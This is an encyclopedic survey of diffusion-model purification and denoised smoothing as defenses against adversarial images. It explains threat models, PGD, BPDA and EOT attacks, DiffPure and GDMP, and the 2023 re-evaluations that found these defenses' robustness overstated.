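# Diffusion-model purification and denoised smoothing as defenses against adversarial images

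## Background: adversarial images, attacks on defenses, and how diffusion models remove noise

Diffusion-model purification is a defense for image classifiers, the neural networks that assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. An attacker can often make a classifier assign the wrong label by altering a picture very slightly. The defense leaves the classifier unchanged but first passes each picture through a purifier, which adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The aim is to remove the attacker's alteration along with the noise. Denoised smoothing uses the same networks to clean and classify many noisy copies of one picture. It then takes a vote among the resulting labels and uses the vote to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer.

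Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much protection purification gives, and most of the disagreement is about how to attack it properly. Their terms come from earlier research on attacks and defenses.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that a classifier that labels x correctly mislabels x + δ. A claim to resist such changes means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that work on defenses is not scientific without a threat model, because there is often no experiment that could contradict the defender's claim.

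Most work on images limits the size of δ in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single pixel value, while an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The usual budgets are those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by up to eight steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

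These limits are not meant to describe real attackers. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model "highly limited" but argue that a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on CIFAR-10 carry over poorly to higher resolutions. Both objections are fair, but the budgets remain in use because they make results comparable.

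A white-box attacker knows the full design and all the weights of both the classifier and the defense, a black-box attacker cannot see the internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers normally judge a defense against the white-box attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input count as such a key, so the attacker may know their distribution but not their values. This exception matters for purifiers because they draw new noise on every run.

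### How an attack searches

The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, computes how L changes with each pixel value, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it. For an ℓ∞ budget Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

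x′ ← Π[ x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ]

where x′ is the current altered image, y the true label, η the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Π is a projection: it moves any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times, often from several random starting points.

The same paper used PGD as the basis for a defense called adversarial training, the main alternative to purification. Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images and fits the classifier's weights to minimize the loss on the altered versions. It has become the standard defense, but Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, object that it takes more computation than ordinary training and that most versions protect only against the kind of attack used in training.

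Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero in computer arithmetic when the classifier is very confident. They propose AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Combining different attacks helps because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.30% accuracy on clean images,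 the cross-entropy attack left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, while the attack with the scale-free loss left 41.16%.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defenses. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leading model in 2021 classified 92.23% of images correctly when they were clean and 66.56% under attack.

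The RobustBench rules exclude diffusion purifiers that draw fresh noise, because they bar defenses with random components. They also bar defenses that run an optimization loop for each input and defenses whose gradients are generally zero. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably for these kinds of defenses, so each one needs an attack designed for it. Any figure for such a purifier's robustness therefore depends on how good an attack the evaluators built.

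### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

Gradient-based attacks depend on accurate gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a defense spoils those gradients, on purpose or by accident, and so looks strong even though the harmful perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, under the threat models their designers had chosen.

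"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three causes of gradients that are unreliable for attacking a defense. Some defenses contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others are random, so the gradient from one run may not be much use for attacking the next. Others feed a network's output back into it many times, and the gradient through such a long chain can vanish or explode. A diffusion purifier that denoises step by step is both random and very deep, so its gradients may be unreliable for the second and third reasons. The purifier may still be robust, but a failed attack is weak evidence of that until someone has checked the gradients.

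Athalye and colleagues also list signs that something is wrong with an attack: a single large step beats many small ones, black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, or random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient search missed. The attack's success rate should also rise to 100% as the perturbation budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

Two repairs from that paper recur throughout the work on purification. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defense normally in the forward direction and swaps the awkward part for something simpler when computing the gradient. For a purifier g the obvious substitute is the identity function, because a purified image should look much like its input:

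∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker therefore takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original image. This takes little compute, but it ignores how the purifier's output changes with its input.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking randomized defenses. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image, averages the gradients, and steps in the average direction, so that the perturbation works against the defense's typical behaviour rather than a single run. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in their tests of randomized defenses and found accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure in seven of nine cases. EOT is easy to omit by mistake. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defense that masks parts of the image at random and reconstructs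 them, which its designers had tested using BPDA without averaging over the masks.

BPDA and EOT are techniques used in adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a defense and target its specific weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

### Bounds from above and from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can compute it for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may cause the classifier to mislabel more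 of the images.

Certified accuracy approaches from the other side. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the label of a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with such a proof. Images without a proof may be perfectly safe, so this figure understates the truth, often by a wide margin. For the same classifier and the same budget,

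certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

Randomized smoothing, the voting method that underlies denoised smoothing, yields certificates of this kind for ℓ2 budgets.

Because purification involves randomness, a classifier may label the same altered image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Evaluators must therefore first define what counts as a successful attack. Papers that use different definitions can report different robust accuracies for the same defense.

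### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually destroys images. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the forward process has 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with a variance β_t that rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. The noisy image at any step t is

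x_t = √α_t · x + √(1−α_t) · ε

where x is the clean image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t is the product of the factors (1−β) up to step t. (Ho and colleagues write this product with a bar over the α.) It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t goes from almost clean to almost pure noise.

Training a diffusion model requires clean images but no adversarial images or classifier, so a defender can attach a pretrained diffusion model to a pretrained classifier. Each training iteration picks an image, a step t and a noise sample ε, and combines them into a noisy image x_t. The network ε_θ(x_t, t) then predicts ε, and the loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

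Papers on purification often speak of the score instead of the noise. The score at step t is ∇log p_t(x), the direction in which a noisy image would have to move to become more probable, where p_t is the distribution of images at that noise level. The two are the same thing up to a factor: a network that predicts the noise perfectly on average gives the score as −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1−α_t). Song, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, used the score to describe the whole process in continuous time. Noise enters according to one stochastic differential equation, and a second equation, running backward in time, takes it out again:

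dx = [ −½β(t)x − β(t)∇log p_t(x) ] dt + √β(t) dw

Here w is random noise and dt is negative. Nie and colleagues built DiffPure, the best-known purifier, on this pair of equations.

Given a noisy image x_t, there are two ways back to a clean one. Step-by-step denoising goes from x_t to x_{t−1} and on down to zero. At each step it subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and, except at the last, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise:

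x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1−α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t z

with z a new Gaussian sample and σ_t its size. A one-shot estimate solves the noising formula for x and calls the network once:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1−α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

Because training minimizes squared error, the one-shot estimate x̂ approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, and at high noise levels this average is blurry. Step-by-step denoising produces one of those possible images, with sharp detail that the network has partly made up. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that every step already computes a one-shot estimate, which the sampler then mixes back with the noisy image. Step-by-step denoising can take hundreds of network calls, but some samplers, such as DDIM, need fewer because they take larger steps. Lee and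 Kim (2023) compare DDIM with the original sampler in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

How much of the original image survives depends on the timestep t. Ho and colleagues took noisy photographs of faces and denoised each several times. When they started from a small t, the results differed only in fine detail. When they started from a large t, the results shared only large-scale features. A purifier needs an intermediate t, which adds enough noise to disrupt the adversarial perturbation but leaves the image's class recognizable.

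A rough calculation shows why the idea is attractive and why it might fail. On the schedule above, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale that diffusion models use. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise in any single pixel value is typically much larger than the perturbation. But the attacker chooses all 3,072 values together. If a perturbation uses its full budget everywhere, the total shift along its direction is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The noise alone does not erase such a perturbation, so any protection must come largely from the denoising that follows.

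## Purification with a pretrained diffusion model, 2018 to 2022

Researchers used generative models to clean adversarial images several years before diffusion models were good enough for the job. They reasoned that a network trained only on clean images learns what such images look like, so replacing a suspicious input with the nearest image the network can produce should remove whatever an attacker added.

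### Purifiers before diffusion

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. To purify an input x, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and the classifier receives G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues claimed that this works with any classifier and against any attack, because training the GAN involves neither. In the same year, Yang Song and colleagues proposed PixelDefend, which uses a network that estimates how probable an image is to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255, and dismissed attacks through the whole purifier because they require too much computation and their gradients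 vanish.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to remove that obstacle and cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. They also found that placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Defense-GAN resisted attack better. Its designers had not claimed that it was secure on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They searched over the generator's input z for images that the generator could produce, that were close to the original, and that fooled the classifier. The search always succeeded, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, so it returned a different image and often escaped the attack by accident. A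 BPDA attack on the real system then reduced accuracy to 55%. The experiment exposed a weakness in the reasoning behind Defense-GAN, because it showed that the generative model can produce images that fool the classifier.

The next group of purifiers used energy-based models, in which a network assigns each image an energy E(x) that is low for likely images. Purification repeats the update

x ← x − (a/2)∇E(x) + √a · ε

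where a is a step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise, so the image drifts towards lower energy with some random jitter. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, point out that this typically takes more than 1,000 steps. They list the strongest of these purifiers, by Hill and colleagues, at 84.12% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.90% under BPDA with EOT at 8/255.

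Yoon and colleagues' own purifier, ADP, is the closest forerunner of the diffusion methods. It replaces the energy function with a score network trained to remove Gaussian noise. ADP adds noise to the input once, follows the score for a few deterministic steps, and averages the classifier's output over ten runs. Its accuracy was 86.14% on clean images and 69.71% under the strongest version of BPDA with EOT that they tried.

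The added noise was essential. Without it, ADP's accuracy was 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random perturbations. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one such as BPDA, it is a standard sign of gradient masking, so the 76.87% almost certainly overstated ADP's robustness. With the noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, higher than under BPDA, so this sign of masking was no longer present.

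### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues released in May 2022, adds noise as ADP does but removes it with the full reverse process of a diffusion model. Time runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), so a purification timestep t* of 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of the usual 1,000. The defense adds noise to the input up to t* in a single operation, then solves the reverse stochastic differential equation from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001, which takes 100 calls to the network when t* is 0.1. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image. Nie and colleagues used public diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (a set of celebrity portraits) without further training.

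Measured robustness depends heavily on the fresh noise that the reverse process adds at each step. A diffusion model also has a deterministic reverse equation, which in theory produces the same distribution of images. When Nie and colleagues used it instead, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Either the randomness breaks up perturbations or it makes the attacker's gradients too noisy to use, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

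### Two theorems and the choice of t*

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of attacked images. Let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after the forward process has run to time t. The gap between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p_t‖q_t), which is zero only when two distributions are identical, changes at the rate

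dD/dt = −½β(t) · ∫ p_t(x) ‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dx

The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when the distributions coincide. Adding noise therefore always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and for any tolerance there is some t* at which the gap is within it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise will "wash out" the perturbation.

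The theorem is correct, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. Its proof assumes only that the two distributions are smooth and decay quickly, not that the perturbations are small. Noise therefore also brings the distributions of cat and dog photographs closer together, and by the same argument it removes the difference between the classes.

Theorem 3.1 also concerns whole distributions, whereas an attacker chooses one input. For a single image x and its attacked version x + δ, the noisy versions are two Gaussians with different centres. At t* = 0.1, a full-budget perturbation on CIFAR-10 puts those centres about ten standard deviations apart, so someone who knew both x and δ could distinguish the two noisy versions with an error rate below one in a million. The denoiser does not have this information and may well remove the perturbation anyway, but the theorem does not guarantee that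 it will.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With probability at least 1 − p,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_p + γ · C_s

γ is half the total of β(t) up to t*, so it grows with the amount of noise. C_p depends on the number of pixel values and on p, and C_s is twice an assumed upper limit on the length of the score. Nie and colleagues use the bound to argue that t* must not be too large, because the second and third terms increase with t*.

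That use is fair, but the bound cannot show that purification works. Its first term is the size of the original perturbation and the other two are never negative, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the defense does nothing. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the second term alone is at least 26 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the full-budget perturbation has length 3.5. Even a small distance would not show that purification works, since adversarial perturbations are by definition small changes that alter the label.

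The theorems describe a trade-off but don't give the best t*, so Nie and colleagues found it by experiment. As t* increased, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Their main CIFAR-10 tests used t* = 0.1 for the ℓ∞ budget and 0.075 for the ℓ2 budget. They used 0.15 on ImageNet and values up to 0.5 on the portraits, where they allowed perturbations of 16/255.

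### The adjoint method

Attacking DiffPure with gradients requires differentiating through every denoising step. Standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each network call, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Earlier work on purifiers avoided this problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients such as BPDA.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images rather than storing them, so memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes. The method starts from the purified image and the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that image. It then solves a second differential equation from time 0 back up to t*, retracing the image's path with the same random noise as before and updating the gradient at each point using the derivative of the denoising equation there. At t* this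 gives the gradient with respect to the noisy image, and one more multiplication gives the gradient with respect to the attacker's input.

The gradients are exact only if the solver retraces the path exactly, and a solver with finite steps makes small errors. Nie and colleagues checked this on a one-dimensional Gaussian example whose true gradient is known, and found that the error shrank steadily as the steps got smaller. They also report that reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. Neither check compares the adjoint gradient with the true gradient of a real diffusion model, whose score is far more complicated than a Gaussian's.

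### DiffPure's original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure mainly with AutoAttack, using gradients from the adjoint method. They ran the standard version and a version for randomized defenses, which averages gradients over 20 draws, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They compared DiffPure with the best adversarially trained models that used no extra training data.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | DiffPure, clean (%) | DiffPure, robust (%) | Best adversarial training, robust (%) |
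|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03 | 78.58 | 78.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68 | 80.60 | 80.86 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 | 44.39 | 39.25 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63 | 43.18 | 35.50 |

DiffPure clearly outperformed adversarial training in the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10 and matched it in the ℓ2 tests. Its lead on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is less certain. Because the attacks took so much computation, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 randomly chosen images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. On the same images, most of the adversarially trained models scored within 1.5 points of their published figures, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50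 scored 2.9 points above its own.

Some details of the evaluation design also favour the defense. The version of AutoAttack built for randomized defenses was not reliably the stronger attack, since in a few cases the standard version, which does no averaging, lowered accuracy more. Taking the lower of two overall accuracies is also more lenient than counting an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, which Athalye and colleagues recommend.

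Nie and colleagues reported two checks for gradient masking. In the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, DiffPure classified 85.42% of images correctly under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, well above the 70.64% under the full AutoAttack. Averaging over more than about five draws did not help the ℓ∞ attacker further. DiffPure passed both checks, which are appropriate but can only rule out useless gradients, not merely inaccurate ones. Later re-evaluations with other attacks found considerably lower robustness.

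Nie and colleagues used BPDA with EOT to compare DiffPure with older purifiers, because AutoAttack could not handle the older ones. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 81.40% and ADP scored 70.01%. On the portraits, DiffPure kept 90.63% accuracy at detecting eyeglasses, while the best GAN-based purifier kept 75.00%. Accuracy was lower for detecting smiles, at 59.12% for DiffPure and 40.40% for the best GAN-based purifier.

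With the same classifier and budget on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored almost 11 points higher under BPDA than under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. BPDA was therefore a markedly weaker attack on DiffPure, and probably on other diffusion purifiers.

### Guided purification

Also in May 2022, *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar purifier, GDMP, with two additions meant to ease the trade-off over t*. One is to purify in several rounds with a little noise each, so that a later round can remove what an earlier one missed. Without correction, though, the image drifts further from the original with every round, and accuracy eventually drops.

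The other addition, guidance, supplies that correction by pulling the image back towards the input during denoising. At each step GDMP adds noise to the input up to the current level, giving x_adv,t, and measures its distance D from the image in progress, x_t. It then draws the next image from a Gaussian with a shifted mean:

mean = μ − s · Σ · ∇D(x_t, x_adv,t)

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance the diffusion model would have used anyway and s sets the strength of the pull. D is either the mean squared error or the negative of a standard measure of structural similarity.

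The obvious danger is that the input contains the perturbation, so pulling towards it may bring the perturbation back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and vary the strength over time:

s_t = a · 3√(1−α_t) / (γ√α_t)

Here γ is the attacker's ℓ∞ budget (unrelated to the γ in Theorem 3.2) and a is a hand-tuned constant. The pull is strong at high noise levels, where the noise is much larger than the perturbation in each pixel, and weak near the end, where the noise would no longer hide the perturbation.

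GDMP's main results are 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 70.94% on ImageNet at 4/255, both against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier. This is an easy test for a purifier, and DiffPure scored 89.58% in a similar one. Guidance added little on CIFAR-10, where GDMP reached 88.74% without it.

GDMP scored 79.57% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. On ImageNet with a ResNet-152 classifier, it scored 68.8% under BPDA at 16/255, five points below its accuracy on clean images. Nie and colleagues had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 40.93% on ResNet-50 with a smaller budget of 4/255, using gradients through the purifier. The classifiers and purifiers differ, but a gap this large more likely reflects a weak attack on GDMP than a much better defense.

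GDMP scored lower in later tests, which also cast doubt on whether guidance helps. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), Lee and Kim compared three types of guidance using gradients through a shortened version of the purifier and found GDMP most robust without guidance.

### The case for purification

Researchers developing these purifiers saw two main advantages over adversarial training: the classifier needs no retraining, and the defense requires no assumptions about the attack.

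Yoon and colleagues note that a purifier can be trained without class labels and separately from the classifier, so it should reduce accuracy on clean images less. The WideResNet that Wang and colleagues used still drops from 95.10% to 93.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images when GDMP is added, and DiffPure's clean accuracy at t* = 0.1 is even lower. But the same purifier works with any classifier. This helped most with DeiT-S, a vision transformer, because adversarial training recipes developed for older convolutional networks don't carry over directly to transformers. Purification can also be combined with adversarial training, and DiffPure gave higher robust accuracy with an adversarially trained classifier than with an ordinary one.

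To test the second advantage, Nie and colleagues ran three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, using t* = 0.125 throughout. The third attack, StAdv, slightly shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their values directly, so an ℓp budget does not describe it well.

| Defense | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | ℓ2 1.0 (%) | StAdv 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
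| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure does not fail badly against unseen attacks. It outperformed methods designed for such attacks by about 30 points for ℓ∞, 36 for ℓ2 and 5 for StAdv. These results were the best evidence for purification in 2022, although they too depend on how well the attacks worked.

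Diffusion purification still involves some assumptions about the attack. The best t* depends on the size and type of perturbation, and GDMP's guidance formula includes the attacker's budget. Purifiers that add Gaussian noise also handle some kinds of damage better than others. When Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on a standard set of everyday corruptions, average accuracy rose from 71.89% to 77.45%. Nearly all of the gain came from noisy images, where accuracy rose from 42.37% to 84.68%. On images with simulated weather, ADP lowered accuracy from 86.23% to 77.98%. Nie and colleagues name colour changes as a weakness of DiffPure.

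Nie and colleagues also concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on a V100 graphics card at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification, and an ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 took 17.14 seconds. Attacking or evaluating the defense means repeating the purification many times. With 100 denoising steps and 20 draws to average, a single attack step on CIFAR-10 needs 2,000 network calls before the gradient computation begins. Athalye and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a defense is no more robust if it only makes a successful attack take ten times as long.

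## The first re-evaluations, 2023

Lee and Kim, in March 2023, and Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack* that November, attacked DiffPure with better gradients. Both groups found that it classified about 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, compared with the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had reported. They first had to overcome practical difficulties that had kept earlier evaluators from attacking purifiers directly.

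### Why purifiers are hard to attack

Backpropagation through a purifier needs more memory with every denoising step. Kang and colleagues measured memory use on CIFAR-10 with 16 images at a time. Five denoising steps took 14.5 gigabytes and 20 steps took 38.8. Thirty steps did not fit on a 49-gigabyte graphics card, and DiffPure uses 100. Even with enough memory, the attack is slow. Lee and Kim estimate that one full test through 30 network calls would take almost ten days on an A100 card.

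Depth also makes the gradients more likely to vanish or explode. A hundred passes through a network with tens of layers form a chain of thousands of layers, and the attacker's loss normally depends only on the classifier's output at the end of that chain.

Randomness then adds noise to whatever gradient survives, because each draw sends the same image along a different path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, later measured the effect of averaging the gradient over several draws. A 20-step PGD attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 69.04% with one draw per step and to 55.96% with ten, and GDMP's to 53.13% and 40.97%. An evaluator who averages over too few draws can easily overestimate a defense's robustness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) treats it as an open question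 whether the randomness in such defenses helps at all or only makes them harder to evaluate.

Most designers of purifiers had avoided the memory and depth problems by using BPDA, which they treated as the strongest white-box attack available.

### Lee and Kim's surrogate process

A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Lee and Kim used this flexibility to attack purifiers. Their surrogate process adds the same noise as the real purifier but denoises in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients through the surrogate, uses them to alter the image, and then runs the image through the full purifier to test the attack. For DiffPure, they lengthened each step from 0.001 to 0.005, which reduced the number of network calls from 100 to 20. GDMP purifies in four rounds of 36 denoising steps each,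 and the surrogate used six steps per round.

The evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation bound of 8/255. The attack ran for 200 PGD steps, averaging gradients over 20 random draws at each step, and the reported results are means over five runs. ADP, the older score-based purifier, takes at most eight purification steps, few enough to compute exact gradients without a surrogate.

| Purifier | BPDA (%) | PGD+EOT, adjoint gradients (%) | PGD+EOT, backpropagation (%) |
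|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91 | – | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | – | 24.06 |

The attack worked even with a rough surrogate. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 50.12% with ten network calls instead of 20, and to 62.93% with only four. The four-call surrogate still gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method, which in theory gives the gradient through all 100 steps. Because the attack grew stronger as the surrogate came closer to the real purifier, 46.84% is probably still too high. At t* = 0.2, however, extra steps in the surrogate sometimes weakened the attack, perhaps because each one adds more random noise.

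These DiffPure results mix two changes, since the surrogate differs from the adjoint method both in how it computes gradients and in how many steps it takes. Lee and Kim separated the two in a further experiment. They ran DiffPure with its deterministic reverse equation in ten steps, few enough to fit in memory, and attacked all ten with backpropagation and, separately, with the adjoint method. Backpropagation reduced accuracy to 35.96% and the adjoint method only to 70.47%, so the whole gap comes from errors in the adjoint gradient. The long steps may have caused some of these errors, because Nie and colleagues had measured 39.86% accuracy on the same equation using AutoAttack and adjoint gradients. Long steps can't explain the result on DiffPure itself, where the adjoint attack used the original step of 0.001.

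In 2019, Carlini and colleagues had recommended a related check, which is to attack a defense with its random numbers held fixed. If that fails, the attack itself probably contains a mistake. The deterministic equation removes all of DiffPure's randomness except the noise added at the start, and the adjoint attack still mostly failed.

Better gradients also changed the assessment of two design choices. The first was GDMP's guidance, which pulls the image back towards the input during denoising. Under BPDA, accuracy was 75.23% without guidance, 75.59% with guidance by squared error and 74.02% with guidance by structural similarity, so the choice seemed not to matter. With gradients through the surrogate, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with squared error and 6.88% with structural similarity. Accuracy on clean images rose in the same order, from 87.70% to 89.96% and 93.75%. These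 results fit a risk that Wang and colleagues had acknowledged, that guidance can bring the perturbation back.

Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure does better with an adversarially trained classifier than with an ordinary one. Lee and Kim also compared such a classifier with and without purification, and found that purification lowered its robust accuracy. One strong model had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. The two findings are compatible, because 58.24% is still higher than the 51.13% that DiffPure reached with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture.

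### Why AutoAttack suits randomized defenses poorly

Lee and Kim used surrogate gradients and the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, and measured accuracy under attack of 63.60% for DiffPure and 59.53% for ADP. Plain PGD with EOT gave lower figures, 46.84% and 33.48%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the difference for DiffPure was small, 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT.

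PGD ran for 200 steps in this comparison and AutoAttack for 100, which may explain part of the difference. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) had already reported the same pattern in a defense that crops, blurs and otherwise alters each image at random. On CIFAR-10, that defense classified 61.13% of images correctly under AutoAttack combined with EOT, and 33.83% under an ordinary EOT attack.

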